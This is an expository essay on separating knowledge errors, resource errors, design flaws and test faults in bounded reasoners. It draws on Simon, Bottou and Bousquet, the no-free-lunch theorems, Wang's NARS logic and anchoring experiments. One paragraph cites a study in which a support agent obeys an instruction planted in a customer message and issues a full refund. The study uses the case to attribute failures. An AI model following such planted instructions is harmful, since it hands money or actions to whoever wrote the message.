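# Reasonable mistakes and design flaws in reasoners with limited knowledge and resources

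## What makes a mistake reasonable

A bounded reasoner is a person or machine that must answer questions with finite knowledge, time and memory. Every actual reasoner is bounded and sometimes gets things wrong. Some of these mistakes come from bad design, but others would be made by any reasoner with the same knowledge and resources, however well built. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to tell the two apart. The AI researcher Pei Wang bases his theory of intelligence on the assumption that knowledge and resources are insufficient. The distinction matters most to anyone who tests a system and has to decide what to conclude from its errors.

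A hypothetical program sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous from a short written description of the cap, gills and stem. It labels as edible a mushroom that the answer key lists as poisonous. The species may have been missing from its training examples, or the owner may have stopped the training early to save money. Its rules may look at one feature at a time, when the only sign of danger is a ring on the stem together with white gills. Or the program may be right, and the person who wrote the answer key misidentified the mushroom. The score sheet would show the same error in all four cases.

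### The terms

Apart from the question itself, a reasoner's design, experience and resources determine its answer. Its design is whatever its builders fix: the architecture, learning rule, training objective and control settings. Its experience is the data and observations from which its knowledge comes. Its resources are the time, computation, memory and output length available for a task.

A knowledge error is one the reasoner would have avoided with the right additional experience and the same design. A resource error is one it would have avoided with more time, computation, memory or output length, and the same design and experience. A design flaw is a feature of the design that causes errors a better available design would avoid with the same experience and resources. A test fault is an incorrect mark caused by the test, through an unsolvable question, a bad scoring rule or a mistake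 in the answer key (as with the mushroom).

The word "available" in the definition of a design flaw limits the comparison to designs that somebody could have known about and built. Some possible program has the right answer for this very mushroom built into it, but the lack of that program should not count as a flaw.

These categories overlap. Suppose that the program needs a thousand examples of a species to recognise it, while a rival design needs ten. If the program fails to recognise the species after a hundred examples, that is a knowledge error, because more examples would fix it. It is also the result of a design flaw, because the rival design would fix it too. A mistake is therefore reasonable only if it is a knowledge error or resource error that one would also expect a well-designed system in the same position to make. The program's mistake is not reasonable, because a well-designed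 system would have learned to recognise the species from the hundred examples.

### What the reasoner had when it answered

The phrase "in the same position" refers to the moment of answering. Suppose two hundred mushrooms with a certain description have all turned out edible, the program labels the next one edible, and it is a poisonous lookalike. The label is wrong, but the evidence supported it. A second program that labels this mushroom correctly by tossing a coin deserves no credit for the answer. People who know the outcome find it hard to judge an answer by the evidence available at the time, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

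The idea of judging reasoners by their means goes back at least to the economist Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, economists had assumed that decision-makers have complete information and unlimited powers of calculation. Simon wanted to replace this assumption with an account of behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. The same entry quotes a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which somebody must bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory of rational belief requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, which includes the digit, so the bettor must compute it. This would be wasteful if the computing cost more than the prize. In that case, a bettor who guessed wrong would have made a resource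 error, but guessing would still have been sensible.

It seems fair to ask that a person's beliefs not contradict one another, but limited resources can make this impractical to check even for a small set of beliefs. The textbook method is a truth table, which has one line for every way of making the beliefs true or false, so n logically independent beliefs need 2^n lines. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined an ideal computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10^23 lines a second. If it had been running since the big bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10^41 lines, while the table for 138 beliefs has more than 3 × 10^41. Because each added belief doubles the table, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more beliefs. Cherniak roughly estimated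 that a human mind contains some three million elements. Other procedures check many sets of beliefs far faster than a truth table does, but nobody has found one that is fast on every set.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a disagreement over whether people must be consistent even though nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency. Some philosophers appeal to the principle that "ought implies can" and conclude that nobody is at fault for leaving the full check undone. Others keep perfect consistency as an ideal, much as physicists keep models without friction, and hold that real reasoners do better the closer they come to it. On their view, a reflective adult who checks many beliefs is more rational than a child who checks few. Critics of this ideal reply that it is unclear what a reasoner with no limits would be, or whether it would reason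 in any recognisable sense.

An evaluator doesn't need to settle this, and can use the ideal to judge whether an answer is wrong and an attainable standard to judge whether the reasoner, or its builder, is to blame. The Stanford entry makes much the same distinction in arithmetic. The same axioms determine the correct sum for children and adults, but advice on improving someone's arithmetic has to take account of what that person can do. In computer science, the corresponding attainable standard is bounded optimality, which a program meets if it is the best one that a given machine can run.

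### The counterfactual test

Applying each definition requires finding out what would have happened under other conditions. In the counterfactual test, the evaluator changes one of three things (the reasoner's design, experience or resources), holds the other two fixed, and checks whether the error goes away.

The evaluator should first check the answer key, because no change to the program will fix a test fault. The evaluator then changes the experience by adding labelled examples of the missed species and retraining the same program with the same settings. The retest needs fresh specimens, because a program that has memorised the one mushroom it got wrong may be as bad as ever on its relatives. The evaluator changes the resources by keeping the examples and the rules but training for longer, or by allowing more time per question if the system searches for its answer. The evaluator changes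 the design by training a different kind of program on the same examples for the same computing time. An error that disappears after the first change suggests a knowledge error, after the second a resource error, and after the third a design flaw.

*Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty* (Fu, 2013) describes an early automated method related to this test. (The paper was posted online in 2013, but the newest works it cites are from 1988.) The method turns an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from hand-written rules, into a network. Each node stands for a fact, each connection for a rule, and the connection's weight for the strength of the rule. Every input has two nodes, one for the observed value and one for the actual value, with an adjustable connection between them, so the network can represent doubt about the data as well as the rules.

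When the system reached a conclusion that an expert rejected, Fu retrained the network on that case with backpropagation, which sends the error backwards through the network and adjusts the weights that contributed to it. He proposed doing this three times, once with the rules locked, once with the input connections locked, and once with nothing locked. Each run either resolves the error or fails to, so there are eight possible outcomes.

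| Rules locked | Inputs locked | Nothing locked | Fu's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Success | Revise either one; an expert chooses |
| Success | Failure | Success | Revise the input data |
| Failure | Success | Success | Revise the rules |
| Failure | Failure | Success | Revise both |
| Failure | Failure | Failure | Deadlock; an expert must resolve it |
| Success | Success | Failure | Unlikely; ignore |
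| Success | Failure | Failure | Unlikely; ignore |
| Failure | Success | Failure | Unlikely; ignore |

Fu dismisses the last three rows based only on experience, but there is also a reason to dismiss them. A network with nothing locked can make any change that worked with something locked, so a failure there means only that the training went wrong. The top row is more troubling because either repair works, so the test doesn't identify the cause and a human has to bring in some other consideration.

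The evidence for the scheme is thin. Fu took a set of 50 rules for diagnosing jaundice and, in ten experiments, added between one and ten wrong rules to it. Retraining never left more than two of the wrong rules or deleted any of the original 50, and it raised average accuracy from 78.5% to 95.5%. But Fu measured accuracy on the same 20 patients' cases used for retraining. And since Fu added bad rules but no bad data, the experiments do not test whether the eight readings are correct. The scheme also separates faulty rules from faulty inputs, which is not the same as separating design from experience. Its contribution is the method of locking one part, freeing another, and using the result to identify the cause.

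Researchers now apply the same method to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps and call other software as they go. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund, decides to comply, and issues it. The step that pays out the money only carries out the decision made in the step before. To find the step that caused the outcome, Shah's software returns to a chosen point in the run, has the model decide again, plays the rest of the task forward many times, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. Having a language model read the transcript and name the step responsible takes less computation, but Shah reports that the best accuracy for this on one benchmark is about 14%.

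Shah also explains why changing one thing at a time can mislead. If a failure occurs only when two steps both go wrong, repairing either one prevents it. Each step then looks wholly responsible, and the blame adds up to about 200%. If the model also redoes the second step, the new version will usually prevent the failure whether or not the first step is repaired, so neither step gets any blame. Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. Here it gives each of the two steps half the blame. On an artificial case with a known answer, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two faulty steps and roughly zero to a step that played no part, against a true total of 0.91. Shah has validated it only on artificial cases. Still, the lesson also applies to design, experience and resources. An evaluator who has tried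 each change singly should also try them in combination, as Fu did with the run that locks nothing.

Holding everything else fixed is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, say that researchers commonly define the cause of an agent's failure counterfactually but then infer it from the transcript without rerunning anything. They argue for rerunning the agent and measuring how faithfully the rerun restores the original situation. In their own trial, they saved 24 states of a simulated task in which software tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed that they departed from the original run. They did so in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time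 and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The trial used no language model and the final scores never changed, so it remains open how much such errors distort real attributions.

*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failed run if at least one replacement for it makes the run succeed. This test locates the error but does not show whether the step went wrong for lack of knowledge, for lack of time or because of the design. A step can also be responsible in this sense even though it was the most sensible thing to do at that point.

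### Splitting an error rate into four parts

The counterfactual test deals with particular errors. For systems that learn from examples, statistical learning theory offers a companion that deals with the whole error rate. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, work with four predictors, which one can label A to D:

- A is the best predictor possible, given the kind of description that the system receives.
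- B is the best predictor that the design can express.
- C is the predictor, among those the design can express, that best fits the training examples at hand.
- D is the predictor that the training actually delivers, which may fall short of C if the training stops early.

Write E(A) for the average error of A on new cases, and so on. Then

E(D) = E(A) + [E(B) − E(A)] + [E(C) − E(B)] + [E(D) − E(C)]

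The equation is trivially true, since everything on the right cancels except E(D), but it is useful because its terms measure different sources of error. E(A) is the irreducible error. The three brackets are, in order, the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the design; the estimation error, which comes from having a finite number of examples; and the optimisation error, which comes from incomplete training. Bottou and Bousquet average these terms over the random draw of training examples.

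Suppose now that the mushroom program errs on 22% of new mushrooms, and that the parts are as follows.

| Part | Points | Source | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 5 | Some edible and poisonous mushrooms fit the same description | Fuller descriptions |
| Approximation | 4 | The right rules combine features in ways the design cannot express | A different design |
| Estimation | 8 | The program has only 50 examples | More examples |
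| Optimisation | 5 | The owner stopped the training early | Longer training |

An evaluator could recover most of these figures by running the counterfactual test in sequence. Training to completion brings the error from 22% to 17%. A very large supply of examples, again with full training, brings it to 9%. The best possible design would bring it to 5%, though in practice evaluators can only estimate that floor from the best predictor found so far. The remaining error is irreducible only for a given description of the mushrooms, so the floor might drop if the collectors also recorded each mushroom's smell.

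The parts are differences between error rates, so they do not show what caused the error on any individual mushroom. Out of a hundred mushrooms the program gets 22 wrong, but nobody can pick out the eight errors caused by the shortage of examples. Predictor C may well miss some mushrooms that D happens to get right. To find the cause of a particular mistake, the evaluator has to go back to the counterfactual test.

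### Why the parts interact

It is tempting to read the table as a verdict, with 4 points against the designers and 13 points excused. That would be too quick, because changing one part changes the others. A more flexible design lowers the approximation error, but it has more ways to fit 50 examples by accident, so its estimation error rises. It also takes longer to train. For one simple class of designs with d adjustable numbers and n examples, Bottou and Bousquet give an upper bound on the estimation error that is proportional to √(d/n). Doubling the adjustable numbers then calls for twice as many examples just to keep the bound where it was. (They add that this bound is too pessimistic in many cases.)

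Suppose a flexible design cuts the mushroom program's approximation error from 4 points to 1 but raises its estimation error on 50 examples from 8 points to 14. The total error is then 5 + 1 + 14 + 5, or 25%, which is worse than before. Now suppose that with 5,000 examples the estimation error falls to 1 point for the old design and 2 for the flexible one, and that the owner pays for enough extra computing to keep the optimisation error at 5. The old design then errs 15% of the time and the flexible one 13%.

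The inability to express certain rules is a design flaw at 5,000 examples but was not one at 50, at least compared with the flexible design, which would have done worse with so few examples. Part of the 8 points of estimation error would also be due to a design flaw if another available design started with better expectations about mushrooms and learned more from the same 50 examples.

Incomplete training can also be the right choice. Bottou and Bousquet find that when examples are plentiful and computing time is short, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the predictor after looking at a single random example, gives some of the best results on new cases. Yet it is among the worst methods for minimising error on the training examples. Each adjustment takes little computation, so the program can learn from more examples in the time available. An evaluator who looked only at how well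 the program fitted its training data would penalise it for using limited time sensibly.

### Why no design is best everywhere

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a design that keeps every part of its error small on every problem. They imply that if all possible problems are equally likely, every learning algorithm performs equally well, on average, on cases outside its training data. Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, reviews them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

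Suppose a program that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous has three left that it has not seen. There are eight possible outcomes for the three. If all eight are equally likely whatever the training examples were, any set of three predictions gets one and a half right on average. Studying the training examples does not help, because under this assumption they carry no information about the remaining mushrooms. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states Wolpert's 1996 result for two-class problems in the same terms: every learner averages exactly 50% on unseen cases.

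Researchers often compare several algorithms on data held back from training and keep the one that does best. Wolpert concludes that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping the one that does worst works equally well. Anyone who prefers to keep the best one is therefore assuming something about which problems the world contains, and Wolpert remarks that nobody has managed to write that assumption down formally.

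He uses the theorems to show that success comes from the fit between an algorithm and the problems it meets, without claiming that all problems are equally likely. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a second version that needs no averaging. For every learning algorithm, there is a situation in which its expected error exceeds one quarter while some other algorithm makes no errors. Every learner that works from data alone must therefore have an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others, which helps it in some environments and hurts it in others.

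How much this matters in practice is debatable. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the problems people care about have much structure in common, and that neural networks have a bias that suits this structure well. If so, one design can work well across a very wide range of real tasks. Wolpert cautions that pointing out that the real world is not uniform is not enough to show which algorithm suits it. Showing that requires evidence about the algorithm and the world together.

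When we judge a program's mistakes, we can call it well designed only for a particular environment. A rule that relies on gill colour may work very well in Finnish forests and be dangerous in Australian ones. The theorems don't make every mistake reasonable, though. If the makers sell the program for use in Australia, and another available design does better there with the same examples and computing time, the program has a design flaw, however well it does in Finland.

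### What an evaluator gains

The first benefit of knowing what kind of cause produced a mistake is knowing what to fix. Shah makes the same point about finding the step that caused a failure. The owner of the mushroom program can recover at most 5 points by paying for more training and at most 8 by collecting more examples. With 50 examples, hiring engineers to build the more flexible design would make the results worse. If the problem is in the answer key, all three would waste money.

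Telling these errors apart also improves forecasts. A knowledge error should recur on the same species until somebody supplies the missing examples, and then stop. Resource errors should become more frequent as tasks get longer or deadlines get shorter. A design flaw should persist despite more teaching and more time. An evaluator who mistook the 8 points of estimation error for a design flaw would predict that the program will still perform badly with 5,000 examples, which is wrong according to the figures above.

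The separation also makes comparisons between systems fairer. Suppose one program errs 22% of the time after training on 50 examples, and a rival errs 15% of the time after training on 5,000. The first program would also have reached 15% with 5,000 examples, so the gap is no evidence that the rival has a better design. If two programs train on the same examples for the same number of hours, the difference in their scores does reflect their designs, at least for that amount of data and time. Matching a program and a person in this way is much harder, because the person has spent decades looking at other things before seeing the first mushroom.

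## A reasoning program built to work with too little knowledge

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, keeps a record of why it gave an answer. Most programs don't, so an evaluator who wants to find the cause of an error has to change something and run the program again. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has been developing NARS since the early 1990s. He calls it non-axiomatic because it can revise anything it has learned, whereas an axiomatic system derives everything from fixed statements that it treats as true.

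*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has too little knowledge and too few resources to solve its problems perfectly. Wang calls this condition the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, under which a system must meet three requirements. It must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory that it has to ration. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value the longer it takes. It must also be open, so users can tell it or ask it anything in a language it can read, even if this contradicts its beliefs or exceeds its skills.

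An open system has to attempt unfamiliar tasks, even though refusing them would be an easy way to avoid mistakes. Wang credits Simon's bounded rationality as an influence, but he points out that a reasoner with bounded knowledge could do very well by accepting only the tasks it can already handle. A mushroom program, for example, would rarely be wrong if it declined to judge any unfamiliar species.

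### Why no answer is guaranteed

In *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, Wang (2012) first describes an idealised reasoner to show what a system gives up under the assumption. The idealised reasoner receives all its information at the start, has time to derive every consequence, and treats whatever it cannot derive as false. Nothing can overturn its answers, because no new information will arrive.

NARS has none of these advantages. It is open to new evidence, so the next observation may contradict any generalisation, however many cases support it. Its time is also limited, so it must leave out some considerations it has identified as relevant, and one of them might have changed the answer.

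The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine must be either an axiomatic system or an arbitrary and irrational one. Wang replies in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2007) that open systems are a third kind. An open system's conclusions may conflict with new information, and even with one another, but the system is not arbitrary if its rules are justified.

For Wang, that justification is adaptation. The system uses past experience to predict the future and divides its limited resources among unlimited demands. Some strategies do this better than others, even though none guarantees the right answer. A program that ignores its experience has no basis for its predictions, and one that spends its time badly will overlook more of what it knows. Wang uses the term "relative rationality" for getting the best result that the available knowledge and resources allow.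 (Resource-rational analysis in psychology applies a similar standard to people.)

He adds that adaptation is only an attempt. If the future differs from the past, an adjustment will fail and may even leave the system worse off. Wang still counts it as adaptive because he judges it by the experience the system already had. By the same standard, the mushroom program's mistake after two hundred edible specimens was excusable. Wang also accepts David Hume's point that nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past. The system may assume a resemblance, but he denies that it can assign even a probability to it.

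He argues that adaptive systems do better than programs with fixed responses when the environment changes, but not too fast. When it hardly changes, a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient. Nothing works in a completely unpredictable environment.

### Two numbers for every belief

NARS attaches two numbers to every belief, because a plain "true" or "false" would not show how much evidence stands behind it. Write w⁺ for the amount of evidence in favour of a statement and w for the total amount, for and against. Then

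frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

The constant k is the amount of future evidence that the program compares with its past evidence. Wang uses k = 1 in his examples. Suppose the program has observed eight birds and all eight could fly. The belief "birds fly" then has a frequency of 8/8, or 1, and a confidence of 8/(8 + 1), or about 0.89. Wang writes this pair as (1, 0.89). A hundred flying birds would raise the confidence to 0.99, but no finite number would raise it to 1.

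Both numbers are necessary. A statement with one case for it and one against has a frequency of 0.5, and so does a statement with 500 cases on each side. But the first has a confidence of 0.67 and the second 0.999, so one more case would change the first statement's frequency far more.

Confidence measures how far the frequency could move when the next k units of evidence come in, not the probability that the belief is right. If the ninth bird flies, the frequency of "birds fly" stays at 1, and if it does not, the frequency drops to 8/9. The difference is 1/9, which equals 1 − c. Wang stresses that high confidence makes a frequency harder to change but does not show that it is closer to the truth. An evaluator who read (1, 0.89) as "89% likely to be true" would judge the program on a claim that is not in its output.

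### The penguin that should fly

A user now tells the program that penguins are birds. When a user gives no numbers, Wang's implementation assigns the statement the pair (1, 0.9), equivalent to nine pieces of favourable evidence. The program has never come across a penguin, and the user asks whether penguins fly.

The program combines "penguins are birds" with "birds fly" by deduction. When both premises have a frequency of 1, so does the conclusion, and its confidence is the product of theirs, here 0.9 × 8/9, or 0.8. The examples in SWI-Prolog's *Pack narsese*, an add-on for a logic programming language, follow the same rule, with two premises at (1, 0.9) yielding a conclusion at (1, 0.81). Confidence therefore falls with every further step, and a chain of three such premises would give 0.73.

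So the program answers that penguins fly, at (1, 0.8). Solving the formula for w shows that this is equivalent to four pieces of evidence, fewer than support either premise. The answer is wrong, but it is a reasonable knowledge error, because a careful person who had seen eight birds, all of them flying, and knew only that penguins are birds would say the same.

The program then observes forty penguins, one after another, and none of them can fly. Each observation counts as one piece of evidence against "penguins fly". When two beliefs about the same statement rest on separate evidence, Wang's revision rule adds their amounts of evidence together. After n flightless penguins, the program has 4 pieces of evidence in favour out of 4 + n.

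| Flightless penguins seen | Frequency of "penguins fly" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

Readers can check the second row against SWI-Prolog's *nal examples*, a file of test cases for Wang's logic, in which a belief at (1, 0.8) is combined with contrary evidence at (0, 0.5) and becomes (0.8, 0.83). The frequency never reaches zero, because the four original pieces of evidence stay in the count, but after the fifth penguin the program stops expecting them to fly. An evaluator can predict this change, so if the program still expects penguins to fly after the sixth or seventh, inexperience no longer adequately explains the mistake.

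### How the same program could be badly designed

NARS separates design from experience more sharply than most systems do. Wang says that its grammar, inference rules and control routines are mostly built in, apart from some adjustable settings. Its beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience and remain open to revision. So we can alter the built-in part, give the program the same information about birds and penguins, and see what changes.

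Suppose first that the revision rule does not prevent evidence from being counted twice. Before seeing any penguins, the program merges its belief that "penguins fly" with a copy of that belief. The four pieces of evidence become eight, and further rounds make them 16, 32 and 64. Confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.98, although the program has seen no new birds. After forty flightless penguins, the frequency is 64/104, or 0.62, and the program still predicts that penguins fly. The original design gives a frequency of 0.09 on the same evidence.

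Wang describes this danger as an endless loop in which a belief strengthens itself. NARS merges two beliefs only if its records show no evidence in common. Otherwise, its choice rule keeps the belief with the higher confidence and leaves the other out of the answer.

A program could also have the choice rule but no revision rule. Each flightless penguin on its own supports "penguins do not fly" with a confidence of 1/2. The old belief that penguins fly has a confidence of 0.8, so the program chooses it every time. Even after seeing four thousand flightless penguins, the program would still answer that penguins fly, because it never combines the evidence from them.

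The remaining flaw is in how the program divides its time. NARS works on many tasks at once and gives more time to those with higher priority. Suppose the forty penguins are in memory but not yet merged, merging each one takes one step, and the program must answer after a hundred steps. It spends 97 steps on whether water is a liquid and merges only three penguins. The frequency is then 4/7, or 0.57, so it answers that penguins probably fly. This is a resource error because more time would have corrected it. But it is not a reasonable mistake, since a better division of the same hundred steps would also have corrected it.

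This last verdict needs checking, because NARS sets priorities partly from experience. If every urgent question so far had been about water, preparing for another one may have been reasonable. The evaluator would have to find out whether the built-in routine gave water its high priority or the program learned it from experience.

### Reading the record of evidence

For each belief, NARS stores what Wang calls its evidential base, a list of the inputs the program used to derive it. The evidential base of "penguins fly" at (1, 0.8) contains the observations of eight birds and the user's statement that penguins are birds. An evaluator can compare this list with everything else in the program's memory and with a log of how the program spent its time.

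| What the evaluator finds | Likely cause of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No penguin observations in the evidential base or elsewhere in memory | Knowledge error |
| The same observation behind two beliefs that the program merged | Design flaw: double counting |
| Penguins in memory but not in the evidential base, with time to spare | Design flaw: failure to revise |
| Penguins in memory but not in the evidential base, after the program spent all its time on relevant work | Resource error |
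| Penguins in memory but not in the evidential base, after the program spent its time on water | Design flaw, unless experience justified the priority |

The evidential base alone separates only some of these cases, since the last three look identical without the log.

The list also leaves out how much each input contributed. Wang says this would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out without more information about how the program derived the belief. Two chains of reasoning from the same inputs can end in different pairs of numbers. The evaluator can't rely on asking again, because the program's memory has changed in the meantime and the second attempt may take another route. A fair rerun has to start from a saved copy of the program's whole state. Such a copy can easily be incomplete, as in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's trial, where the saved states lacked one detail about random numbers.

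Each merged belief inherits the inputs of both its parents, so NARS caps the length of the lists and drops some entries to keep them from growing without end. Two beliefs may then share an old observation that neither list still contains, and the program will merge them and count that observation twice. Wang accepts this as a consequence of finite memory. He argues that it happens only when the common source lies many steps back, because the lists retain all recent sources.

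Double counting is a design flaw in a program that has no safeguard against it. Here the safeguard exists but fails for lack of space, so the double counting is a resource error that longer lists would prevent. Whether the error is also reasonable depends on the alternatives. If someone found a more compact way to store the same information and so caught more overlaps in the same memory, Wang's method of dropping entries would become a design flaw.

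### Could this excuse any error?

Wang reports that NARS reproduces several well-known human biases, which he regards as inevitable consequences of adapting with too little knowledge and time. He thinks psychologists misclassified them because they judged people by classical logic and probability theory, which ignore those limits. A critic might worry that this defence could excuse any error. An open system can always learn more, so for any wrong answer, some experience would have corrected it.

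The worry is justified if an error can be excused just because more experience would fix it. Even the program that recounted its four pieces of evidence until they became 64 would eventually reach the right answer. It needs 65 flightless penguins to bring the frequency below one half, while the sound program needs five. Its error after forty penguins is therefore a knowledge error by definition, but it is not a reasonable mistake, because a well-designed program would have given the right answer after the same forty penguins.

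Wang's standard leads to the same verdict. He judges an adjustment by the experience the system has had, and by then this program has strong evidence that penguins don't fly. Lack of experience excuses the answer it gave before it saw its first penguin, but not mishandling penguins it has already seen.

The rest of the objection concerns the rules themselves. The course notes *NARS as an AGI* call a conclusion "reasonable" if the available evidence supports it. In practice, Wang's formulas determine how much support the evidence gives. If a conclusion were reasonable simply because it followed the formulas, no mistake could count against them.

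Suppose a program using these formulas counts each of the forty penguins as a bird that cannot fly. The frequency of "birds fly" drops to 8/48, or 0.17, and the program predicts that the next robin will not fly. Another design might group the same observations by species, treat the penguins as one flightless kind among several that fly, and predict that the robin will fly. If that design also did better on other questions of this sort, counting individual birds would be a flaw, even though the first program applied the formulas correctly.

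*PLN and NARS* (2024) compares Wang's logic with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a system that uses different formulas for reasoning under uncertainty. The two can draw quite different conclusions when they generalise from examples, because PLN follows the rules of probability much more closely under some conditions. They cannot both be the best available design for the same environment, so one of them may be making avoidable mistakes there.

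The constant k raises the same question on a smaller scale. Wang imagines choosing between two answers, one that has passed 19 of 20 tests and another that has passed all n of its tests. NARS compares them by expected frequency, (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k), where w⁺ is the number of tests passed and w is the number taken. The two answers tie at n = 6 if k = 1, and at n = 9 if k = 2. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and says that it is hard to name a best value without assumptions about future experience.

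That is a fair defence of a designer who has to choose k before knowing where the program will be used, but it is weaker once the program's task is known. An evaluator can then give two copies with different values of k the same experience and the same time, test both on several hundred questions from that task, and see which makes fewer mistakes. If one value does clearly better, keeping the other is a design flaw, at least for that task. Wang's theory shows how to judge a conclusion by its evidence, but his account of the logic does not supply the kind of comparison needed to judge the rules.

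### Should success count for more?

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that coping with too little knowledge is a key mark of intelligence, and that completing tasks is not enough. A nematode worm, for example, thrives on simple strategies because its needs are simple and its surroundings are stable. But they think Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system.

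Crosby and Shevlin call one of them the Resilient Expert, which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever runs short. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days, and a running estimate of its own movements. Its navigation seems intelligent even though it rarely lacks the means to navigate. The other is the Fragile Genius, such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but cannot reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin say that most of us are like this, since few people could find food or treat an injury without their culture and its technology. They propose that the definition should give more weight to the complexity of the tasks a system can solve.

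Wang partly anticipates this in the 2019 paper to which Crosby and Shevlin were responding. He writes that the assumption of insufficiency applies to a system's overall situation, so a bee may have all it needs for one task. Crosby and Shevlin quote this passage and reply that we can imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain whom we would still call intelligent. That looks like a fair point if we consider only the definition. Wang could answer that such an expert must once have lacked the knowledge and acquired it. But then the expert's intelligence would depend on its history, and people seem willing to call the expert intelligent now as well.

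Wang has a stronger case that a program's success can be a poor guide to its design. What NARS can do at any moment depends mostly on what it has experienced, so a high score may reflect a rich education. Engineers can also build or train a program that does well on an IQ test but cannot do or learn anything else. And a program may succeed by checking every possibility in turn, which few people would call intelligent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, reject the last point because they do not think we normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied.

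Both sides are partly right about how to evaluate mistakes. If adaptation is only an attempt, a program that constantly adjusts but always fails would still count as adapting. That may be the right judgment in a chaotic environment, where no other program would have done better. In a stable environment, repeated failure is evidence against the design if a rival with the same experience and resources succeeds. Wang would compare systems by how efficiently they learn rather than by what they can already do, but measuring that also requires counting their correct answers after training.

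## Human estimates that stay too close to a starting number

Unlike NARS, people keep no record of the evidence behind their answers, so psychologists have to find the causes of human errors by experiment. One error they have studied closely is anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays too close to a number they have just considered.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that started from 10, and 45 in a group that started from 65. The medians differed by 20 points, more than a third of the 55-point difference between the starting numbers, even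 though those numbers were irrelevant to the question.

In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upwards, but not by enough. After three numbers, the first group would have reached 336 and the second only 6.

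The students made a resource error, since they could have worked out the right answer with a pencil and a few minutes. The United Nations question is harder to classify. The participants didn't know the percentage, but the two groups presumably had roughly the same knowledge, so missing knowledge cannot explain why their answers differed.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* describes mental shortcuts of this kind as economical and usually effective, although they lead to systematic errors. *Reason and Rationality* sets out a widely discussed interpretation on which such experiments have "bleak implications". On this view, ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and fall back on simple rules that lead them badly astray. Tversky and Kahneman's finding that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring seemed to support this view, since payment should have reduced it if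 people had only been saving effort.

### Stopping before the answer is right

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2018) defends a different explanation, that anchoring is a side effect of using time well. People start at the anchor and adjust their estimate in small steps, each of which takes time. They stop when another step would improve accuracy too little to justify the time, and this usually happens before the estimate has moved far enough.

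In the full model, each step is a small random change to the estimate. The mind always accepts a change that makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less plausible. After enough steps, the starting number no longer affects the estimate. But later steps improve the estimate less than early ones, so it is rarely worth taking them all.

Computer scientists had already asked when a machine should stop computing. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a 1987 paper that appeared online in 2013, describes a program in an intensive-care unit that has to decide whether to give a patient a costly treatment. The longer the program computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has a certain condition, but the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz therefore multiplies the value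 of the estimate by a factor that shrinks with time. The product rises to a peak and then falls, and the program should stop at the peak.

He then adds a cruder method that gains precision quickly at first but more slowly in the long run. For the original patient, the method that starts more slowly reaches the higher peak. If the patient suddenly shows signs of a dangerous lack of oxygen, delay does more harm and the cruder method is the better choice. Someone who knew only how precise each method could eventually become would recommend the wrong one in that emergency.

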